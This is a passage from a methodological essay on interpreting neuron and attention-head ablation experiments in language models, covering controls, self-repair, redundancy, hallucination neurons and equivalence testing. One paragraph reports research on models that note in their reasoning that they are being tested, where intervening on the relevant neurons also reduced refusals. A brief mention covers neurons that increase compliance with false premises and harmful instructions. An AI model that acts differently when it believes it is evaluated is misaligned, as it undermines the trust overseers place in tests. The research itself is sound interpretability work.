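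So the mask did more than remove topic information and leave GPT-2 answering at random. It may have steered the model away from the target topic, or the model may have started giving one of the other answers whatever the true topic. A confusion matrix, which counts how often a model gives each answer for each true topic, can distinguish these cases. The table shows four made-up results for 100 sports headlines. The last three have the same accuracy.

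| Masked model | "Sports" | "World" | "Business" | "Science" | No topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Avoids "sports" | 7 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Collapses onto "world" | 7 | 91 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stops naming topics | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 78 |

The last row could apply to GPT-2. Haider and colleagues added the topic labels to its vocabulary as special entries, so a masked model could answer with an ordinary word instead of a label. Unless the scoring compares only the four labels, such an answer counts as wrong, and chance accuracy is no longer 25%.

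A collapse in accuracy can still mean that the model has lost the concept, because a model without the information may default to one wrong answer and score 0% even if the masking doesn't push it towards that answer. A classifier that has lost sports but still recognises the other three topics could identify sports by elimination and score 100%. Accuracy after a concept is lost therefore depends on what the model does by default, and the chance level is only a rough guide.

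NeuronLens also aims for more than lost information. Haider and colleagues define the ideal intervention on a concept $c$ as one that turns the model $M$ into a model $M'$ with

$$M'(x) \begin{cases} \neq M(x) & \text{if } M(x) = c, \\ = M(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a classifier lost all information about sports and guessed at random among the four topics, it would still repeat its old answer on a quarter of these headlines, short of the ideal of changing every answer. To reach that ideal, it would also need to default to another topic or be pushed towards one. The ideal is suitable when the goal is to suppress an answer, but as a test of whether the mask removed a concept, it favours interventions that do more than remove the concept.

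### A push compared with lost information

The model's scores can distinguish a push toward one class from lost information even when accuracy can't. Suppose the log-odds of "sports" are 3 and 1 on two sports headlines and −1 and −3 on two others. A push that subtracts 2 from every score leaves 1, −1, −3 and −5. Accuracy on the sports headlines falls from 100% to 50%, but both still rank above the others, so the AUC remains 1. The push has the same effect as raising the decision threshold by 2, and the model keeps the information that separates the two groups.

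In real models, the change differs between items. If $d_i$ is the change in log-odds on item $i$ and $\bar{d}$ is the average change over $n$ items, the share that a single constant shift explains is

$$\frac{\bar{d}^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2}.$$

It is 1 if every item moves by the same amount and 0 if the changes cancel out.

The study of cognitive impairment, *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used this measure. Its researchers looked for MLP neurons that were active more often for one of the two diagnoses, "healthy" or "impaired", and set 0.5% of all MLP neurons to zero. In Kimi-Audio, masking the "healthy" neurons changed the answer to "impaired" for 88% of the speakers the model had correctly judged healthy, compared with 16% for random masks. The table covers the four masks the researchers examined most closely. The rank correlation compares the order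 of the recordings before and after masking.

| Model and input | Masked neurons | Share from a constant shift | Rank correlation | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | healthy | 91% | 0.925 | −0.059 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech | impaired | 89% | 0.953 | −0.040 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech and transcript | impaired | 89% | 0.964 | +0.001 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | healthy | 61% | 0.935 | 0.000 |

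In all four cases, the mask mainly pushed the model toward one diagnosis and left its ability to tell the two groups apart about the same. The first two masks lowered the AUC more than random masks did, so they may also have removed some information. But neither drop differed significantly from zero after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

In a task with two answers, any shift in the model's scores toward one answer looks specific to a class. A shift toward "impaired" lowers accuracy on healthy speakers and can only raise it on impaired ones, whichever neurons cause it. If removing a random set of neurons happened to cause this shift, the set would look like a group of "healthy" neurons. A drop in accuracy on one class is therefore weak evidence that the removed neurons represent that class without a comparison with removing other neurons.

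### Comparing with random units

The simplest control is to mask the same number of random units. For the earlier comparison of five copying heads (0.412 nats) with random heads (0.029 nats), Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five from the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

But four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, and later layers build on the output of these. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer, leaving out the selected heads. Their average effect was 0.051 nats, so layer position explains only a small part of the difference. If $k$ of $B$ random sets match or exceed the selected one, the one-sided p-value is

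$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}.$$

In both comparisons, none of the 1,000 random sets of heads had an effect as large as that of the selected heads, which gives $p = 1/1001$, the lowest value possible with that many draws. Huang selected the heads on half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half. Without this split, the selected heads would have had an advantage over random ones because they would have been chosen for having the largest measured effects on the same examples.

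Matching the number and layer of the units may not be enough if the selected units are unusually active, because setting a very active unit to zero is a larger change. The impairment study therefore used activity-matched controls for the eight masks with the strongest effects. Each mask had 20 control sets of other neurons from the same layers that were active about as often and had similar average activations. Six of the eight masks still had significantly larger effects than their controls, including all four in the table above.

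Controls can also overturn an apparent result. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) adapted a method that neuroscientists use to locate functions in the brain. The researchers searched 11 language models and 5 vision-language models for units that responded more strongly to one kind of problem than to a similar one. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones.

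They then set 1% of the units to zero. Removing the top-ranked units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing random or bottom-ranked ones. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom-ranked units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing top-ranked or random ones. This may be because activations can be negative. If the ranking kept their sign, the bottom-ranked units may have included some with large negative values, which zeroing changes a lot.

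A control has to go through the same procedure as the real mask. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected neurons in a Llama model for six emotions and four rhetorical devices, such as metaphor and sarcasm. Setting these neurons to zero raised accuracy in 8 of the 10 categories, by up to 10.7 points. The researchers then designed an adaptive mask that weakens activations by a variable amount, which lowered accuracy in all ten categories by 4 to 14 points. But if the adaptive mask fails to lower accuracy on development data, their procedure makes it stronger and changes which neurons it selects. The drop is therefore partly built into the method, even though they measured it on separate test data. A fair control would start from random neurons and adjust the mask in the same way until accuracy fell.

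### Comparing with other tasks

Random controls can't rule out general damage when the selected units are important for everything. Li and Subramani show how easily this happens in a study of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units that seemed to matter most, using two methods based on the estimated effect of changing each unit. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples.

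They then ablated every task's circuit and measured accuracy on every task. With $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, their specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means accuracy on a task falls about as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is. When the circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the average gap was 0.7 points with one selection method and 5.4 with the other. When they were made up of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

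On five of the six tasks, ablating the task's own circuit of heads and blocks did clearly more harm than ablating a random set with the same mix of the two. But the circuits mattered for nearly everything, not just their own tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 units, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks.

The neuron circuits were more specific but less complete. A task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example. Removing the neuron circuit for choosing the right name in sentences like Dahiya and Blondin's did not affect accuracy on that task.

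If masking set A hurts addition but not logic, addition may just be the more fragile task. The case for separate mechanisms is stronger if masking set B also hurts logic but not addition, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Jamaa and colleagues found no sign of one. On all three of their theory-of-mind tests, removing the units selected for mathematics hurt performance more than removing those selected for theory of mind.

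Huang also compared tasks to test whether the heads were specific to copying, but the evidence was inconclusive. The heads' effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads, but about 8% of the random sets showed a difference at least as large. In the larger run, the difference for the selected heads shrank to 0.056 nats. The heads selected in DistilGPT2 did pass the same test ($p = 0.001$). However, arithmetic was a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small's accuracy on it had no room to fall. The impairment study used a task that the models could do, judging the speaker's gender. The four main masks did not change those answers, which is good evidence against general damage.

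Requiring several conditions at once gives a stricter test. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that detect grammatical errors. If a feature penalises errors, removing it should make ungrammatical sentences more likely. They tested 13 types of grammatical rule in six models and set three conditions, each relative to random features:

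- Removing the features makes ungrammatical sentences more likely.
- It leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged.
- It affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 types significantly met the condition on ungrammatical sentences. Only one type, in GPT-2 small, significantly met all three conditions. For subject-verb agreement, removing the features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. These features seem to lower the probability of sentences in general, which would not have been apparent from the condition on ungrammatical sentences alone.

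The condition on relative effects is stricter than it sounds, because Hardy and Padó calculate it from the likelihoods after ablation rather than from the changes in likelihood. A type can pass only if the ablated model assigns a higher likelihood to the ungrammatical sentence on average. Agreement between determiners and nouns ("these dogs") failed even though ablation raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of grammatical ones by only 0.05. Some of the joint failures may therefore be due to the test rather than the features.

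### Restoring the removed value

Another check is to put back what the intervention removed and see whether the behaviour returns. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) restored a single value and recovered 95% of the lost effect, compared with 0% for a random control.

Restoring a removed value can show that an effect came from removing that value rather than from some other part of the edit. But undoing the entire edit always restores the original output, whatever the neurons represent, so researchers learn more by restoring only part of what they removed.

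In the earlier toy network, zeroing the nearly constant neuron $c$ lowers accuracy, but restoring only its average value reverses the drop, so the drop came from losing a constant. If accuracy had returned only after the researchers restored the differences in $c$ between topics, that would have been evidence that the network had lost a concept.

### When behaviour changes for another reason

An intervention can raise or lower a score as expected without working in the expected way. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined a method for improving mathematical reasoning in several languages. The method is based on the idea that information about a problem's language interferes with reasoning in the middle layers. It estimates the directions in which the hidden state differs between languages, weakens them in the middle layers and strengthens them again near the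 output.

They tried 37 versions of such edits on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The table shows the unmodified model, the edit with the highest accuracy, and the edit that produced the most correct answers in the problem's language.

| Setting | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
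| Most answers meeting both conditions | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

With the most accurate edit, 12% of all answers were correct but in the wrong language, compared with 0.2% before the edit. The gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model had become better at the original task. The edit that did best on both conditions improved the combined score by only 1.6 points, and part of that gain may be luck, since it was the best of 37 edits tested on the same problems.

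Punglia and colleagues then tried to get the same gain without editing activations. They left each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English or Chinese. Across the nine other languages, using English raised accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered the share of answers in the problem's language by 65 points, compared with 3.4 and 95 points for Chinese. A change of language can therefore accompany gains of this size even when no activations are edited.

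They also checked whether removing the estimated directions removed the information about language. Probes retrained on the edited activations still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy, so even a real improvement in reasoning would not have shown that the model reasons better without this information.

Damage to something else that the same units represent can be harder to detect than general damage. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied models that sometimes remark in their written reasoning that they seem to be taking a test. They identified the 5,000 MLP neurons whose activations differed most between such remarks and the rest of the reasoning, and fixed each at a constant value. The share of reasoning texts with such a remark was originally between 12.6% and 51.8%,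 depending on the model and the set of questions, and fell to at most 1.4%. Fixing matched random neurons had little effect, and accuracy on tests of general ability did not change, which makes general damage unlikely.

In one model, QwQ-32B, intervening on these neurons also made refusals less common. Feng and colleagues estimate that only 4% to 10% of this decrease occurred because the model's reasoning no longer mentioned being tested, and the uncertainty intervals include zero. Refusals also fell on questions where the reasoning didn't mention being tested with or without the intervention. About half of the decrease came from components in the same neurons' output that affect refusal directly. The remaining 39% to 47% came from other internal changes, which could include a weaker awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words.

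Feng and colleagues found this overlap by separating the neurons' contributions to the two behaviours. The random control could not have revealed it, because it showed only that the selected neurons had a larger effect than random ones, which barely affected either behaviour, and not how many functions the selected neurons had.

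## What does it mean when accuracy barely moves?

A model can rely on a representation and still lose almost no accuracy when researchers mask it, even when baseline accuracy is high and the test set is large. Accuracy may be too coarse a measure to show the effect. Other units may carry the same information, or later layers may make up for what was masked. The mask may also have left part of the representation in place, or acted at the wrong layer or word position. Each explanation needs a different follow-up test.

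### Confidence can collapse while accuracy holds

The quickest explanation to check is that accuracy depends only on whether the right category ranks first, so it can miss a large drop in that category's probability. In Haider and colleagues' test of BERT on DBPedia-14, the unmodified model classified 99.2% of the target category's texts correctly and gave the right category an average probability of 99.1%. Range masking lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, but it lowered the average probability by 76.6 points, to 22.5%. The other 13 categories shared the remaining 77.5%, an average of about 6% each, so the right category could still come first.

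The fall in confidence shows that the mask changed something BERT's scores depend on, but not that BERT lost information about the category. Suppose the right category leads each of the others by 7.3 logits, which gives it a probability of 99.1%. Dividing every score by 5.5 cuts the lead to 1.3 logits and the probability to 22.5%, without changing the order of the categories. Setting half of a layer's neurons to zero could plausibly shrink the scores this way.

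A useful follow-up is to record each text's margin, the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, and repeat the test on texts whose margin was small before masking. Losing information about the category should make some of these answers wrong, whereas only shrinking the scores would leave them unchanged.

### Several units can carry the same information

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the effect of setting neurons to zero by KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-word probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. Zeroing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while zeroing six random neurons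 usually had almost no effect.

Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 after removing any one of them, and 4.56 after removing all six. A researcher who masked them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. In these runs, they had already removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, so the figures don't describe the intact model exactly.

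Some groups have no redundant neurons. In one group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Redundancy and a coarse measure can also occur together. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined how models answer questions about images that conflict with what they have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 attention heads together changed some answers, but 85.5% of those answers stayed the same when the researchers ablated any one head alone. Ablating a single head still moved the margin between the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the changed answers required ablating more than one head.

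When accuracy barely moves, researchers can mask the suspected copies of the representation together and compare the result with masking random groups of the same size. Trying every combination is possible with six neurons but not with hundreds, so they need a way to find likely copies, such as looking for neurons with correlated activations.

### Later layers can compensate

Later layers can offset an ablation even without an exact copy of what was removed. Researchers call this self-repair. After early reports of "backup heads" in GPT-2 small, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair across all the layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind.

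They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they replaced its output at the last word position with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the word the model had originally preferred. If $Y$ is that logit, $z$ the layer's output, $\tilde{z}$ the replacement and $m$ the outputs of all later layers, the two effects they compared are

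$$\text{direct effect} = Y(do(z := \tilde{z},\ m := m_{\text{original}})) - Y,$$

$$\text{total effect} = Y(do(z := \tilde{z})) - Y.$$

The direct effect holds the later layers at their original outputs, so it measures only what the layer itself adds to the final logit. The total effect lets those outputs change, as in an ordinary masking experiment. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be larger, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

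Accuracy can barely move after an ablation because other layers compensate. "The Hydra Effect" describes two ways this happens. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the preferred word, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred word's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer adds 1 logit to an answer that leads by 0.5, removing it should change the answer. With 70% restored, the lead falls by only 0.3 and the answer stays the same.

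Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, can't be the only cause of self-repair, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. The earlier work on GPT-2 small had suggested that dropout was the cause.

A total effect of zero can have two quite different causes, for example in a network whose output is the sum of two components, A and B.

| | Intact output | Remove A | Remove A, hold B at its original value |
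|---|---|---|---|
| B replaces A when A is missing | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B cancels A | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

In the first row, the network's output normally comes from A, although removing A has no effect. In the second, A never affects the final output, because B always cancels A's contribution. In both cases, A has a direct effect of 2 when B is held at its original value. To tell the two cases apart, researchers also need to check what B contributes in the intact network.

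### Newer work on compensation

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, using Mary-and-John sentences like Dahiya and Blondin's. When they removed the three attention heads that mainly supply the right name, that name's lead over the other fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the lead by another 0.57 logits. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

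They also developed a way to find unknown backups. For each candidate unit $u$, it measures how much the effect of removing $u$ grows once a main set $S$ is gone:

$$\text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}.$$

This score picked out the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUC fell to about 0.40 for other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the score seems to find backups for a particular set. The method is practical even when there are too many combinations to test, because the number of runs grows only with the number of candidates.

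The strength of self-repair may depend on a model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the right name in sentences of the same kind, and compared models at the point where the heads had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Pythia-410M made up for all of the loss, while in Pythia-12B about 0.38 logits of it reached the output. They found the same trend in the OPT family of models. For this task, a negligible drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against reliance in a small model than in a large one. Size can't be the only factor, though, since Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the loss on factual prompts.

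Most descriptions of self-repair suggest that the network reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units were already opposing the ablated one, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. They studied four models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried over half of the effect on the judgment. The researchers changed these core neurons in steps and measured the contribution $E_r$ of other units $r$:

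$$E_r(\lambda) = own_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neuron keeps its original value, −1 when it takes its value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a unit that opposes the core neuron. A backup that switched on only after enough damage would bend this line. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well.

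This is good evidence for a gradual response, at least on this task and among units the researchers chose because they promote or suppress words about truth. Gong and colleagues' backup heads also contributed before any ablation, so they were not completely dormant. On either account, the drop in accuracy understates what the ablated unit contributed.

### The mask may not remove the concept

A mask can also leave the concept in place. For example, multiplying a neuron's activation by 0.5 on every input removes no information in principle, because a later layer could recover the original signal by doubling its weight on that neuron.

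Jiang and Punglia and colleagues trained new probes on the edited activations because reusing the old ones would have been misleading. In Punglia and colleagues' study, retrained probes still identified the language almost perfectly, even though the old probes' accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of four models. Guessing among 11 languages would score 9%. Probes on later layers are useful too, since those layers may rebuild the concept from parts of the input that the mask didn't touch. If a probe can still find the concept, a small drop in the model's accuracy is inconclusive, because the model may be using what remains, though the probe doesn't show that it is.

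The replacement value can also leave a signal, or even strengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues express any replacement value $v$ as a dose,

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two matching statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one. Suppose a neuron is at 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 on a true statement, which pushes the model well past "false". On a false statement the dose is +3, which makes the evidence for "false" three times as strong. Accuracy on false statements would then stay the same even if the model relied entirely on this neuron. Using the value from the matching statement instead gives a dose of −1 in both cases.

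### The wrong layer or word position

A model may use a representation at one point and stop using it later. If the news classifier has copied the information that the article is about sports from the word "goalkeeper" to the last word position by layer 6, masking neurons at "goalkeeper" in layer 10 won't change the answer, but masking neurons at that word in layer 3 might.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the layer. The model under study sometimes chose an option by its name when the description pointed to a different one. Blocking the attention links that carried the name in layer 16 reduced these choices by 41.2 percentage points, but only three other layers gave a reduction of at least 5 points. Blocking four neighbouring layers at once had a larger effect than blocking any single layer. The follow-up is therefore to test each layer separately and then several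 neighbouring layers together.

Masking can also miss what a neuron does at other word positions. Shilov and colleagues intervened only at the last position, and point out that in "2+5=" some neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions. Masking a neuron at every position would cover this case but would also do more damage to the model overall.

### Two studies of "hallucination neurons"

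Two 2026 studies of the same kind of neuron reached different conclusions about a small effect. Both followed up *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a sparse classifier to predict whether a model's answer would be a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement, from fewer than 0.1% of its MLP neurons. Multiplying those neurons' activations by a larger factor, within a range of 0 to 3, generally made six models more likely to go along with false premises, misleading context, users' objections and harmful instructions. Both follow-ups measured a different outcome, how often a model answers factual questions correctly.

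In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) scaled the activations of hallucination neurons in three models, using 200 questions from each domain, such as law or science. Setting the neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons barely changed the rate. They concluded that hallucination neurons are "diagnostic markers" of hallucination but not sufficient "causal levers" in such small numbers.

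The p-value alone wouldn't justify this conclusion, but the small effect supports it. An estimate of 0.19 points with p = 0.316 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.6 points. If the neurons caused hallucination, zeroing them should lower the rate, but the interval excludes an average reduction of more than about 0.2 points. Larger effects in opposite directions could still cancel out across models or domains.

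Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, scaled seven to nine neurons in two models with 4 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds.

| Model and questions | No intervention | Neurons set to zero | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, general knowledge | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
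| MedGemma 4B, biomedicine | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The drops after zeroing were statistically significant (p < 0.001 in Gemma and p = 0.026 in MedGemma). Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons from the same layers. However, their significance tests compare zeroing with no intervention. Supporting this conclusion would require testing the difference from random neurons, and they report no such test.

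In Gemma, masking random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost, leaving a difference of 1.0 point. If one mask led to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one on 10% of the 500 questions, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −1.8 to +3.8 points. Even if the same questions were counted as independent across all five seeds, it would run from −0.2 to +2.2. In MedGemma the difference is 2.7 points, but two thirds of it comes from a rise in accuracy when random neurons are masked. That rise is twice as large as the drop to be explained, so random masking evidently matters for effects this small.

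A single average for the random control also hides how much random units can differ. In an exploratory test in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), removing one of three randomly chosen attention heads lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 45.4 points, while removing either of the other two changed it by less than 2 points. The paper recommends comparing a head with 10 to 20 random ones.

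The direction of the effect is another problem for the causal reading. Zeroing neurons that promote hallucination should raise accuracy, but accuracy fell in both models. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, and in MedGemma it did so more than zeroing. These results fit mild general damage better than control over hallucination, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for general damage.

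The two sets of results therefore differ less than their conclusions do. Vaddi and Vaddi's null result is good evidence that their small sets of neurons do not control factual accuracy in those three models, but weak evidence that the models don't use the information the neurons carry. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of their 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set. A sparse classifier tends to keep one neuron from a group of similar ones and drop the rest, so masking only the neurons it selects may leave many near-copies in place. Masking each selected neuron together with those closely correlated with it would test this.

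### How to argue for a true negative

A non-significant drop in accuracy may only mean that the test set was small. Suppose masking changes 10 answers out of 200, six from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1 point (p = 0.75). The 95% interval runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a 4-point drop.

To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers should use equivalence testing: choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 3 points, the result on 200 items fails this test. If the same proportions held on 2,000 items, the interval would run from a drop of about 2 points to a drop of almost zero. The drop would be statistically significant but negligible by the chosen standard.

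If masking switches 5% of answers between right and wrong but has no average effect on accuracy, researchers using the conventional 90% interval need about 1,070 items for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is equivalent to within 2 percentage points, or about 170 items for 5 points. They should apply the same reasoning to the margin between answers or the log-odds, because even a tight interval around accuracy would not have revealed the change in BERT's confidence.

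A narrow interval is of little use if the intervention didn't work. To rule this out, researchers can run a positive control, in which they mask units they already know matter, using the same code, layer and measure, and check that the score falls. The control should be about as subtle as the effect they are looking for, unlike the very easy one in the study of models that give in to pushback. None of Vaddi and Vaddi's conditions noticeably changed the hallucination rate, so their experiment doesn't show how large a change this kind of scaling could produce.

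Using several methods can guard against a fault in any one of them. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in cells. Masking selected attention heads did not reduce its score for predicting the effects of altering genes. Replacing the heads' attention patterns with uniform ones left the score at 0.703 or 0.704, and removing MLP outputs in one or three layers left it at 0.704. Because the methods agree, a fault in one of them is unlikely to explain the result. But the score might respond too little to any intervention of this size. The researchers attribute the result to redundancy, which they could test by disabling the heads and MLP layers together.

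Elazar and colleagues came closer to a convincing negative result when they deleted phrase boundaries from BERT. They repeated the deletion to remove linear copies within the edited state. Accuracy fell sharply when they deleted part-of-speech information, which serves as a positive control. They edited the final hidden state, so no later layers could compensate. But editing there shows only that BERT's output step doesn't need linearly readable phrase boundaries to predict words, and earlier layers may already have used them.
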